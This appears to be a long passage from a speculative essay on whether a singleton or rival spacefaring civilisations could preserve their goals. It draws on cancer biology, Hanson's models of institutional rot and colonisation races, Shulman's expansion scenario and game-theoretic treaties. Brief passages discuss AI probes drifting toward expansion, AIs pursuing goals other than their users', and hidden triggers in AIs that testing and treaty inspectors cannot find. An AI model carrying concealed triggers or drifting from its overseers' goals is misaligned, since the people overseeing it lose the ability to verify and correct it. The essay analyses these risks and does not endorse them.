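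Another model applies more directly to a singleton. In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) imagined factions that choose between accepting the existing order and rebelling at some sacrifice to themselves. A little dissatisfaction usually does no harm, but it can cause a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. The model therefore predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested the model by varying its assumptions. A faction also has little reason to rebel against guards it cannot beat.

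Loss of trust could be harder to guard against. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* suggests that elites, past investments and majority opinion keep a society from changing until distrust of the old ways starts to spread from person to person. The Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and the paper reports that they recovered more slowly each time. This explanation does not require an invader or a large state. AIs that learned from one another might also spread doubts about their institution, which is a reason to keep some copies isolated.

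If decay were a law of all institutions, their design should make little difference to how long they last. The evidence on this conflicts. Scheffer found very little difference in survival between forms of government. But *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) simulated 100,000 full democracies and found that the share that had never become autocracies took 1,450 years to fall below 1 per cent. The corresponding figure for full autocracies was 287 years. These simulations concern changes of regime, which a state can survive, and they run far beyond the age of any modern democracy.

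Lumpenspace expects that if a singleton broke up, selection would resume among the pieces and favour intelligence. After the Roman Empire fell in the west, however, cities shrank and fewer people could read. He could answer that Europe never reunited, and that competition among its states later hastened the growth of science and industry. But this took more than a thousand years, and it happened only because no state conquered all the others. In China, dynasties repeatedly collapsed into war, and another unified empire followed. The pieces of a fallen singleton might likewise compete only until one of them became the next singleton.

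## The animal body and its cancers: suppressing competition from within

A singleton could also fall to threats from within, which Bostrom's definition requires it to prevent along with external ones. Every animal's body faces a similar problem. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, many of which divide and pass on their mutations. Some mutations make a cell divide faster than its neighbours. Cancer begins when a lineage of such cells keeps growing at the body's expense, much as pure expanders would in a society.

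*How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* is a Scientific American article by a psychologist who came to the subject from computer models of cooperation. In such models, cheats generally outcompete cooperators unless something restrains them, such as kinship or a norm of returning favours. Animals have restrained their own cells for more than half a billion years, so a large order can evidently hold down competition among its parts, but we still need to explain what keeps the restraints working.

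### Selection at two levels

Selection acts on the cells within each body and on the bodies within a population, and it can favour opposite traits at the two levels. Price's equation, which Yudkowsky used in its simplest form, has a fuller form that separates them. Let *z* be the share of fast-growing cells with which a body starts life, and *W* the number of offspring it leaves. Then

W̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) + E(W × Δz)

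A bar marks an average over all bodies, so Δz̄ is the change in the average share from one generation of bodies to the next. Cov(W, z) is the covariance between offspring and the share of fast-growing cells, and it measures selection between bodies. It is negative if bodies with a larger share of fast-growing cells leave fewer offspring. Δz is the share a body's offspring start with, minus the share the body started with. E(W × Δz) averages this difference over all bodies, weighted by their offspring, and here it measures selection within bodies.

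Suppose that half the bodies start with 20 per cent fast-growing cells and half with 75 per cent, an average of 47.5 per cent. Over a body's lifetime, fast-growing cells leave four descendants for every three that other cells leave, so their shares rise to 25 and 80 per cent. But fast-growing cells harm the body, so bodies with fewer of them leave three offspring each and the others leave only one. Offspring start with the mix of cells that their parent ended with, so three in every four start at 25 per cent and one at 80 per cent, which lowers the average to 38.75 per cent.

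The average share of fast-growing cells has fallen by 8.75 points. Selection between bodies lowered it by 13.75 points (a covariance of −0.275, divided by an average of two offspring), and selection within bodies raised it by 5. Fast-growing cells therefore became rarer in the population even though they became more common within every body. If all bodies had left the same number of offspring, the average would have risen by 5 points. To keep the average steady, the healthier bodies have to leave about 1.44 times as many offspring as the others.

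A singleton is like a population of one body. The term for selection between bodies is a covariance, which is zero when there is only one body, so whatever selection favours inside the singleton spreads unopposed. With the growth advantage in the example, a variant would grow from one part in a trillion to half of the whole in about 96 lifetimes of growth. A singleton therefore has to keep selection among its own parts close to zero, and it can look to the body for ways to do this.

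### How the body restrains its cells

Nearly every animal grows from a single fertilised egg, whereas offspring in the example inherited a sample of many parental cells. If each offspring grew from one cell instead, a parent that ended life with 25 per cent fast-growing cells would have some offspring with only fast-growing cells and others with none. Offspring would differ from each other as much as possible, but the cells within each body would be alike, so selection within the body would have nothing to act on until a new mutation occurred.

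Vertebrates and many other animals also set aside their germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutant skin cell may multiply a billionfold, but its descendants die with the body. Tumours still form, but each one has to evolve anew from normal cells. Germ-line cells also compete with each other. The mutations behind Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early, help sperm-producing cells multiply, so older men are more likely to pass them on.

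Other controls work inside each cell. Tumour suppressor genes slow or stop the growth of cells that might become dangerous. The best known is TP53, whose protein responds to damaged DNA. According to *The occurrence of cancer in vertebrates* (2020), the protein either slows the cell's growth during repairs or, if the damage is too great, triggers programmed cell death, in which the cell takes itself apart. In most malignant tumours, TP53 is damaged or inactive. The immune system also kills some abnormal cells before they form a tumour. Transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress their immune systems, get cancer about twice as often as other people.

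Stricter control can do harm. In one experiment, mice with an overactive form of the TP53 protein had fewer tumours but aged early. An institution that dismissed every official who behaved oddly might also harm itself.

### How well the controls work

By the time a person reaches adulthood, their cells have copied their DNA about 30 trillion times (Gaughran, Pless and Stearns, 2016, *How elephants beat cancer*), and any of those copies could contain a cancer-causing mistake. About two in five Americans get cancer in their lifetime, and a little under one in five die of it. Even counting only the cell divisions before adulthood, fewer than one in 75 trillion leads to a diagnosed cancer.

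This is still a poor record by the standard of a permanent institution. A lifetime risk of two in five over 80 years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.6 per cent, which is more than 600,000 times the limit for an institution to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Most cancers, however, appear after the age of 50, when people have usually finished having children, so selection between bodies does little to improve a defence that fails only then.

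Comparing large and small animals shows whether the body's control over its cells can work on a bigger scale. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto noted that people get cancer no more often than mice, despite having about a thousand times as many cells and living about thirty times as long. Biologists use the name Peto's paradox for the apparent lack of any link between body size and cancer rates across species.

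Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. They modelled the number of tumours, rather than the proportion of dead animals with tumours as earlier researchers had, and allowed for how many animals of each species had a post-mortem. They also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than others of the same size, which suggests that better defences evolved along with larger bodies. This history reduced the predicted rate of malignant tumours in the Asian elephant by 56 per cent, to about the rate for an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. For the long-haired fruit bat, the reduction was only 12 per cent.

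Studies disagree about whether larger animals get more cancer. *Life history traits and cancer prevalence in birds* (2024) reports no significant link between cancer and body mass in 108 species of captive birds. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025), a reanalysis, reports that larger mammals had more tumours in one dataset but not in another. Even if Butler and colleagues are right that cancer increases with body size, it increases far more slowly than the number of cells. Bodies have therefore grown very large without losing control of their parts, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern a very large domain.

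How elephants resist cancer is less certain. They have about 20 copies of TP53, while people have one. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size*, found that the number of copies increased as elephants' ancestors evolved larger bodies, and that the extra copies make elephant cells more likely to die after DNA damage. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* (2023) notes that mice with extra copies also resist cancer.

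Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that cancer had anything to do with the spread of the African elephant's 19 extra copies of TP53. Fourteen of them now code for 88 amino acids or fewer, compared with 390 in the original gene, and chance alone could explain the pattern in which the copies accumulated. But at least one copy can still do something useful, since *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* (2023) showed that retrogene 9 triggers cell death. Chance may have spread the copies even if one or two turned out to help.

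The same paper mentions a survey that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants. With so few animals, the true rate could still be as high as 8 per cent. *The duality of microchimerism and cancer in parous women* (2025) cites two estimates for mammals overall, 9.82 per cent and 4 per cent, so the elephants' rate may or may not be unusually low.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers have outlived the body in which they began. One is a tumour that dogs pass to each other when they mate. Its cells all descend from those of a single dog that lived at least 4,000 years ago. Another spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite one another's faces. People first noticed it in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. Their immune systems often fail to attack it, partly because its cells display few of the molecules that would mark them as foreign.

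Such cancers are rare, but they show that a part that escapes control can long outlive the order it came from. They survive only by moving into other bodies. A tumour that killed the only dog in the world would die with it, because cancer cells cannot run a body. A rebellious faction inside a singleton might be able to run the whole territory, so the collapse of the old order would threaten it less.

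### What keeps the defences in repair

A defender of the singleton can point out that the body's controls usually hold for decades against billions of dividing cells, although none of those cells understands what it is doing. Accelerationists can reply that the controls exist only because bodies compete. Animals that controlled their cells badly left fewer descendants, and the same selection still removes mutations that would weaken the controls. Traits that selection no longer maintains tend to decay, as eyes have in cave fish.

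Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a general pattern in which a slow outer process corrects a fast inner one. A company plans using sales targets and other internal measures, and if these mislead it for long enough, it goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy reveals very little about which decisions were wrong, because it is a single yes-or-no result for billions of them, but managers cannot argue it away. Like Yudkowsky, Gwern doubts that companies evolve much, but he thinks the threat of failure at least maintains a minimum standard. A singleton would have the fast inner process but no slow outer process to correct it.

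An institution that never died would also lose an advantage that bodies have over their tumours. The body's defences have had hundreds of millions of years to improve, while nearly every tumour starts afresh and has a few decades at most. A faction within the institution could study every failed revolt before attempting its own.

The *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) argues that slack, the freedom that comes from weak competition, tends in practice to produce drift. Like the drift that Taylor describes, this need not lead towards intelligence, as with the cave fish, which lost their eyes without becoming cleverer.

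### Hanson's argument about rot

The economist Robin Hanson applies a similar worry to governments in *Will World Government Rot?*. By rot he means that a system becomes less flexible and harder to improve as it ages. In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he calls software the example that people understand best. Programmers try to build a program from separate parts so that they can change one without touching the others. But new features and new machines tend to require matching changes in several parts, which then depend on one another and make each later change harder. A program can therefore rot even when its stored bits contain no errors. Programmers can tidy up the structure by refactoring it, but Hanson says that this works less well each time and that they eventually throw the program away and start over.

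Hanson sees the same pattern in empires, in legal codes, which become more tangled, and in firms, which grow more slowly as they age. Competitive industries and the living world as a whole keep improving because new firms and species replace old ones. Innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. Hanson leaves open whether global governance is more like a competitive industry or an ageing firm. One danger is that nobody would notice the decay. Armies often begin a war badly after a long peace, but an institution without competitors might never face such a test.

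Hanson's examples show a loss of ability more clearly than a change of goals. A government could become slow and incompetent while still wanting exactly what its founders wanted. Rot would endanger those goals once the government became too weak to stop a faction with different ones. In many of the examples, a changing environment also causes much of the decline. Hanson mentions code for calculating with matrices (tables of numbers), which still works after decades because mathematicians have had no reason to change the definitions. A singleton would have no rivals changing its environment, but its own inventions would still change it.

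### Could a singleton renew itself?

One answer to Hanson is that an institution can deliberately redesign itself without collapsing first. The emperor Justinian ordered a simplification of Roman law, and Hanson says that Google rewrites basically all its software every three years. But a thorough redesign might also replace whatever kept the institution faithful to its goal, and Google has competitors to punish it if it waits too long.

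A singleton would have to rely on its own warnings, which it could ignore. If it controlled all its alarms, it would also be tempted to switch them off. Gwern describes gloves and socks designed to warn people who cannot feel pain about dangerous heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

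A singleton could instead maintain a population inside itself by running many separate provinces, closing those that failed and letting the successful ones found new provinces. The term for selection between bodies would then no longer be zero. Hanson favours something like this in general, with authorities who set the rules of a contest and otherwise leave the contestants alone. Barriers between the provinces would help contain a failure. Australian conservationists have protected some Tasmanian devils from the tumour by keeping them in captivity and on an island the disease has not reached. But the centre would still have no rival of its own, the provinces would come to pursue whatever it rewarded, and the strongest might take it over.

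Restoring officials from stored originals, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would provide some of the protection that the germ line gives an animal, which starts life without its parents' tumours. The cave fish lost their eyes because errors passed from one generation to the next, and exact copies would prevent that. Exact copying can therefore maintain a defence without selection. But an animal's germ line comes from ancestors that each survived in the conditions of their time, most recently its parents. The founders' copies may have passed their tests a million years ago. If the world has changed since, even a perfect copy is obsolete, just as unchanged software can stop working when the systems around it change.

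A government could avoid this by forbidding change, which Hanson finds frightening. Callard asked him why, since people who all agreed not to change could keep their institutions, their culture and their peace. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson also imagines a world government that stays competent by using futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets predict which policies will best achieve a measured goal. He thinks that if the goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, the government might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as its people slowly died out. So he does not treat decay as inevitable. But he told Callard that a society that stands still is safe only while it remains isolated, as Tokugawa Japan was until Perry arrived.

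## Two civilisations racing through space: keeping goals without a singleton

Open competition might leave room for many goals if it ended before the fastest competitor had taken everything. The race to settle space could end this way, because only part of the universe is within reach. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out who would lead such a race after a very long time, and found poor prospects for anyone who wanted to do more than race.

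### Hanson's wildfire

In Hanson's model, colonists send "seeds", probes that can reproduce themselves, to "oases" such as stars. Each seed builds an economy at its oasis and then launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonists want different things, no central power controls them, and the race has gone on long enough that selection has determined who leads it.

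Suppose that a colony gathers resources R before it launches, that each seed costs C, and that A seeds must set out for one to survive the flight. The number of seeds that arrive is then

G = R / (C × A)

If G is greater than one, colonists at the front have more descendants than they need to hold their place. If each colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive, for example, a colony that launched earlier with only 500 would have one surviving descendant, which is enough, and that descendant would be further ahead. Selection therefore favours earlier, faster and riskier launches until G falls to one. The front colonies grow enormously, and nearly all the seeds they launch are lost on the way.

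These colonists devote all their resources to speed. If the danger per light-year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as tough are worth a trillion ordinary ones, so almost any amount of resources is worth using to make seeds tougher. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Slower colonists could follow and live on what the first wave ignored. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume that the first wave does.

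In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave at least a 5 per cent chance that assumptions similar to his would fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He expected life at the frontier to be as hard as it is for most wild animals, with nothing to spare for palaces or sculpture. A strong government near Earth could prevent this only while its economy and technology were still improving quickly. During that time, its richer and better-equipped ships could overrun any colonists who broke the rules. Once technology stopped improving, nobody could catch a frontier that was moving away at close to the speed of light.

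But Hanson also described how other goals could survive. When a colony launches its seeds, a few colonists may stay behind. Leaving them uses so few resources that selection acts against it only weakly. They can then fill the emptied region, and Hanson assumed that later arrivals could not profitably dislodge them. Their goals could be more or less arbitrary, because the race had not selected for them. Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so a ruthless race could leave behind a great variety of goals. An accelerationist can answer that these goals would survive on resources the racers didn't use, and Hanson thought that selection might eventually resume among the colonists who stayed.

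The strength of selection at the front depends on the number of generations. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably make a fast voyage of a million light-years. With hops shorter than that, a wave would need more than 16,000 generations to travel 16 billion light-years, roughly the distance to the farthest reachable galaxies. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a plan by Armstrong and Sandberg that needs far fewer. They argued that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where it would copy itself and send probes to every star. *Space races* contrasts this plan with Hanson's short hops, which give selection many generations to act. With direct launches, the final mix of goals would depend mostly on who launched the probes. But the plan is not designed for speed, and a rival that burned more fuel might arrive first.

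### Expanding now and enjoying it later

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Hanson in 2012 on his own blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Locusts are pure expanders. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy and interesting lives. If they did this as they went, they would lose the race. So they expand at nearly full speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start to use the resources they hold.

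The probes have to carry the goal, but Shulman thought the burden would be tiny. Any probe needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library. Instructions to create welfare later might add a billionth to this data, and the engines, shielding and factories might weigh thousands of times more than the data, so he suggested the instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years.

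The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, whenever this increased the amount they could eventually use. Shulman suggested that Locusts might go as far as dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier, or clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that helped the leaders go a trillionth faster for a while. Such sacrifices gain less as the universe fills up, and at the last galaxies there is nothing left to race for, so the Eudaimonians would stop trading resources for speed well before then.

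In a comment under Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the early frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only after that oasis had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is a good answer if engineers know how to give a machine a lasting goal. If they don't, the Eudaimonians' probes might come to want expansion for its own sake after practising it for billions of years, as Land would expect.

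### How much slower is too slow?

Shulman accepted that in a universe with endless territory, any speed penalty would be too much, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one and take virtually everything outside. He relied on the expansion of the universe to limit the territory within reach, since it carries distant galaxies away too quickly for any probe to catch them. He did not calculate how small the penalty has to be. The calculation below is this report's own and treats space as static.

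Two civilisations start at the same moment, *d* light-years apart. The faster travels at speed *v* and the slower at *v*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the fractional penalty. In the direction that leads straight away from the faster civilisation, the slower one begins with a lead of *d*. The faster one makes up this lead when

*vt* = *d* + *v*(1 − *e*)*t*, so *vt* = *d*/*e*

At that distance, the faster civilisation has caught up even in the slower one's best direction, and the slower one can expand no further. If the neighbours start 10 light-years apart and the reachable universe has a radius of 16 billion light-years, the slower civilisation avoids enclosure only if its penalty is below about 6 in 10 billion, which amounts to losing about ten years over the whole race. Shulman's figure of a trillionth is about 600 times smaller than this limit.

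An enclosed civilisation still keeps the territory it reached first. Its share of the reachable volume depends on the penalty:

| Speed penalty | Share of the slower civilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 49.9% |
| 3 in 10 billion | 32% |
| 6.25 in 10 billion (the threshold) | 12.5% |
| 6.25 in a billion | 0.0125% |

A late start can reduce a civilisation's share more than a heavy payload. If both civilisations travel at nearly the speed of light and one sets out five years after the other, its share falls from a half to about a quarter. If it waits ten years, its neighbour's probes will be arriving as it launches. A civilisation that paused to settle its moral philosophy would therefore lose far more than one whose probes carried a whole library of philosophy. Shulman's design suggests a way to avoid this loss. The probes could leave at once with instructions to obey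 later orders, which would need a signature that no rival could forge.

Luck probably makes the limit less strict. Shulman expected meteorite impacts, supernovae and uneven distances between stars to matter far more than the small delay he had in mind. If these shifted arrival times by a thousand years, falling ten years behind would make little difference. The limit would also be looser if the faster probes had to refuel at stars that the slower civilisation already held, because they would have to go round its territory.

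### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's plan is an example of a more general idea in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was writing about humans competing with AIs that do not share their goals. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want.

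The name comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

Unlike noughts and crosses, competition between agents with different goals may not be symmetrical. In 2025 Carlsmith listed several ways in which the assumption of symmetry could fail. Some of them would handicap any agent that wants something other than expansion, including a paperclip maximiser.

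Wasteful burning is one of these. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, while a paperclip maximiser would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips. Near the speed of light, even a small gain in speed can decide a race between neighbours. A probe travelling at 99.87 per cent of the speed of light needs about twice the energy of one travelling at 99.5 per cent. By the formula above, a civilisation using the faster probes would enclose a neighbour 10 light-years away after only about 2,700 light-years, well inside our own galaxy. The Eudaimonians therefore have to spend almost exactly as much on speed as the Locusts do.

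They can still limit their losses. If they look far enough ahead, they will burn a galaxy only when this wins them more than a galaxy's worth of resources later. They can also copy the Locusts exactly, so they need never end up with less than that would leave them. But if the front can keep moving only by burning everything it reaches, exact copying leaves them nothing. The outcome depends on how much extra speed burning a galaxy provides, which nobody knows.

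Agents that do not care about value drift also save time by not checking their successors' goals. This is how Land's claim that having goals is a disadvantage applies to this race. If probes make 16,000 stops and spend a minute at each one checking that their goal is intact, the total delay is 11 days, which is harmless. If each check takes a day, the total is 44 years, more than four times the delay the slower civilisation can tolerate in the example. Probes that could check their goals in flight would avoid the problem.

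Other handicaps mainly affect civilisations with humane goals. A paperclip maximiser will lie, cheat and steal whenever this helps, while a civilisation with moral constraints will not. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The maximiser could adopt that strategy without losing anything it values, but a humane civilisation that did so would be causing the kind of harm it wanted to prevent, and a later period of happiness might not make up for it.

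A commenter on Shulman's post gave an example of this. If probes are sentient, each one that runs out of energy might experience something like starvation, and in Hanson's model nearly all the seeds perish. One reply was that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing. The commenter added that the probes would spend most of the journey on standby, and later conceded that he had probably been too pessimistic.

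Having to protect people is another burden, because biological humans are fragile and an opponent can threaten them in ways that would not work against a machine with copies of itself everywhere. Any goal that concerns something fragile and irreplaceable creates the same weakness, so an AI whose only goal was to preserve a particular cathedral would have it too.

Differences in persuasion could hurt either kind of goal. Some values may be easier to talk people into than others, and humans may be easier to talk out of their values than machines. But pure expanders could also struggle to win support. A commenter defending Shulman's view against a sceptic argued that the first launch would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would support a plan to create Locusts. Probes that would eventually do something useful could attract investors who wanted scientific information or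 a buffer against aliens.

Carlsmith also worried that less reflective or less cautious agents might do better, even when they were making mistakes by their own standards. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. He added that if their AI respects their mistaken wishes, it will do worse than an AI that pursues its own goal. Christiano replied that they could ask the AI to gather flexible influence and make sure that they stayed in control of it. Dai objected that when Christiano had earlier argued that this kind of AI would be safe, he had described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano also acknowledged the danger that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

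Carlsmith concluded that the assumption may well be false in important ways, and he was most worried about Locusts. Ordinary rivals could agree to stop a wasteful race, but Locusts want the race itself, so he thought the best futures would probably require preventing such agents from gaining power. He also noted that the assumption is extremely demanding if it has to hold against every possible goal. A race-winning goal is dangerous only if someone builds an agent with that goal or such an agent arises by accident.

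### Holding what one has settled

Even a perfect copy of the Locusts' strategy would be useless if the Locusts could later take everything the Eudaimonians had claimed. Once no unclaimed space is left, a pure expander can grow only by conquest, so it will put everything into attack. If both sides hold equal resources and defence takes a hundredth of the resources that attack does, the Eudaimonians need to devote 1 per cent of their resources to defence. If defence takes half as much as attack, they need to devote half. An attacker can also choose where to strike, and the defender's hundred-to-one advantage disappears if the attacker can bring the resources of a hundred star systems against one.

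Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. He made an exception for long-distance weapons, which might take few resources to use, but he thought they would destroy an oasis without giving the attacker its resources. That would deter an attacker who wanted wealth, but would be less likely to deter one who wanted to remove a competitor.

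The most detailed recent argument that space warfare favours defenders is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist. He considers lasers, near-light-speed projectiles and invasion fleets in wars between civilisations that each control a whole galaxy.

A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy would arrive without warning, but its light would take 2.5 million years to reach our galaxy. It could hit a planet in a predictable orbit, but not habitats that had been moving at random since it was fired. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes the same argument and adds that a beam broad enough to hit many things would be too weak to do serious damage.

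Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation of why having to slow down on arrival is such a weakness for an invasion fleet. The attackers can't count on any equipment at the far end to stop them, so they must carry their braking fuel all the way. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, they have to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one. While they brake, probably for thousands of years, their exhaust points at the target and shows the defenders exactly where they are. Magnetic sails would need no fuel, but the drag would heat them and make them glow. The first settlers of an empty galaxy also have to brake, but they need to deliver only one small probe, while an invader has to deliver enough force to defeat an entire economy.

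An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, makes nine objections to Millidge's physics and classes three as major. One is that he ignored diffraction, the spreading of light as it travels. The beam from an infrared laser with a kilometre-wide opening would be more than 20 billion kilometres across when it arrived from Andromeda, wider than the orbit of Neptune. Correcting this error strengthens Millidge's conclusion, because diffraction weakens the attacker's laser.

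The attacker does better over shorter distances. At 10 light-years, the same beam would be only about 95,000 kilometres across, a little over seven times the width of the Earth, and the target would have had ten years to move instead of millions. Shulman's civilisations start this close together and might stay close. If they travel at the same speed, near that of light, neither can reach any star more than about ten years before the other, apart from luck. They could therefore end up with their settlements mixed together in every galaxy. Hanson's defensive advantage depends on the first arrivals having time to build up their oasis, and ten years might not be enough.

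*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that space favours whoever seizes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz writes about military strategy for states rather than war between settled star systems, so his conclusion does not carry over directly to war between galaxies. It is more relevant to the first years of a race, when the competitors are still within easy reach of one another and one might prevent the other from launching.

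Phil Torres argues in Nautilus, using evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely, even if there are no aliens. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, finds his picture largely flawed and calls it Hobbesian, after the philosopher who thought that people without a common ruler would live in a state of war. The disagreement depends partly on weapons, because neighbours have less reason to strike first out of fear if conquest is hopeless.

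Defence may also restrict what the defenders can do with their territory. If safety requires billions of small habitats that move unpredictably, a civilisation has to give up large fixed structures, which might be the most efficient way to use a star. People who want to keep living on Earth would be in more danger than people who don't mind where they live. Dispersal may not protect against some weapons at all. Some physicists think empty space might be able to collapse into a different state, in a bubble that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A conqueror would gain nothing by causing this, but somebody able to cause it could use the threat for blackmail.

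Over very long periods, the expansion of the universe would end wars between distant galaxies by carrying the galaxies out of each other's reach, but it would not separate rivals in the same galaxy.

### Meeting other civilisations

A civilisation that had ended competition at home would face it again if it met expanding aliens. Hanson left collisions between waves from different origins out of his model. If settled territory is easy to defend, a civilisation that expanded slowly keeps what it holds and loses out only on the territory the aliens reached first. But if territory is hard to defend, a civilisation that held back its growth or its weapons to protect its goals could lose everything at the first meeting.

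Almost all the pressure on a civilisation to launch before deciding on its goals comes from nearby rivals. Distant aliens exert much less, provided that they start at about the same time. If they were a billion light-years away, the civilisation could travel about 6 per cent more slowly than they did before they enclosed it, compared with 6 parts in 10 billion for a nearby rival. It could also spend a million years thinking about its goals before launching its first probe and lose only about a thousandth of its share.

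Nobody knows whether any aliens are within reach. Carlsmith guesses that none are, because life may be extremely rare. But if there are any, they could have set out long before humans existed. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, and aliens who left a billion years ago from a billion light-years away, travelling at close to the speed of light, would be arriving about now.

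## An agreement among rival powers

Rivals can avoid a race if they can bind themselves to an agreement before the race starts. For example, two civilisations that each wanted to fill the stars with their own kind of life could divide the galaxies in advance and settle them without rushing. Under such an agreement, agents still have different goals, but those differences no longer affect who ends up with what. The agreement might fix each party's share, tax the fastest growers or forbid whatever gives them their advantage. It lasts only as long as every party able to break it prefers to keep it.

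### When a promise is worth keeping

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two powers each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each power does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

If they expect to meet again, each can promise to hold back until the other races, and to race for ever after that. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much the next round counts compared with this one. It allows both for impatience and for the chance that there will be no next round. Keeping the promise brings 3 in every round, and breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. The promise is worth keeping if

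3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 1/2

Cooperation therefore holds if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 in total and breaking it is worth 14.

This assumes that the victim can punish the cheat later. In a race for a powerful technology, the cheat might gain such a lead that the victim can never punish it. Suppose that a breach wins permanent dominance with probability *q*, and that dominance is worth 5 a round. Cooperation then pays only if

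3/(1 − δ) > 5 + δ(1 + 4*q*)/(1 − δ), so *q* < 1 − 1/(2δ)

At a discount factor of 0.9, *q* has to be below about 0.44. More patience raises this limit only slightly, and never above one half, because a more patient power also cares more about ruling for ever. If dominance is worth 10 a round instead of 5, the limit falls to about 0.2.

Suspicion can break the agreement even when temptation alone would not. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of dominance, each power slightly prefers to cooperate. But a power that holds back while its rival cheats may lose everything, whereas if both cheat at once, we assume they end up in an ordinary race. Under these assumptions, each power should break the agreement first if it thinks there is more than about a one in four chance that the other is about to, so they may end up in a race that neither wants.

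An agreement is also at risk if both sides know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In his talk at the Post-AGI Workshop, Millidge pointed out that AIs with no fixed lifespan would escape this problem. But a race for a decisive lead does end, and the racers may be able to see the end coming.

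### Ways to bind a rival

A treaty with inspectors works by shortening the time for which a cheat profits. Suppose that a cheat collects 5 a round until the other side discovers the breach, and only then finds out whether it has won dominance. At a discount factor of 0.9, the delay matters a great deal:

| Rounds before discovery | Cooperation pays if the chance of dominance is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
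| 3 | 31% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 7 or more | Never |

The table is kind to slow inspectors, because a longer secret lead would also make dominance more likely.

Millidge expects AIs to be much better inspectors than people. A human diplomat has to judge honesty from words and faces, while an AI might read another AI's code and its internal states as it thinks. It would also remember an offence from 60 years ago. These are good reasons for hope, but an AI could read another's code and internal states without understanding them. A hidden trigger like the one that worried Finnveden and colleagues, which nobody can find by testing, would also escape a treaty inspector.

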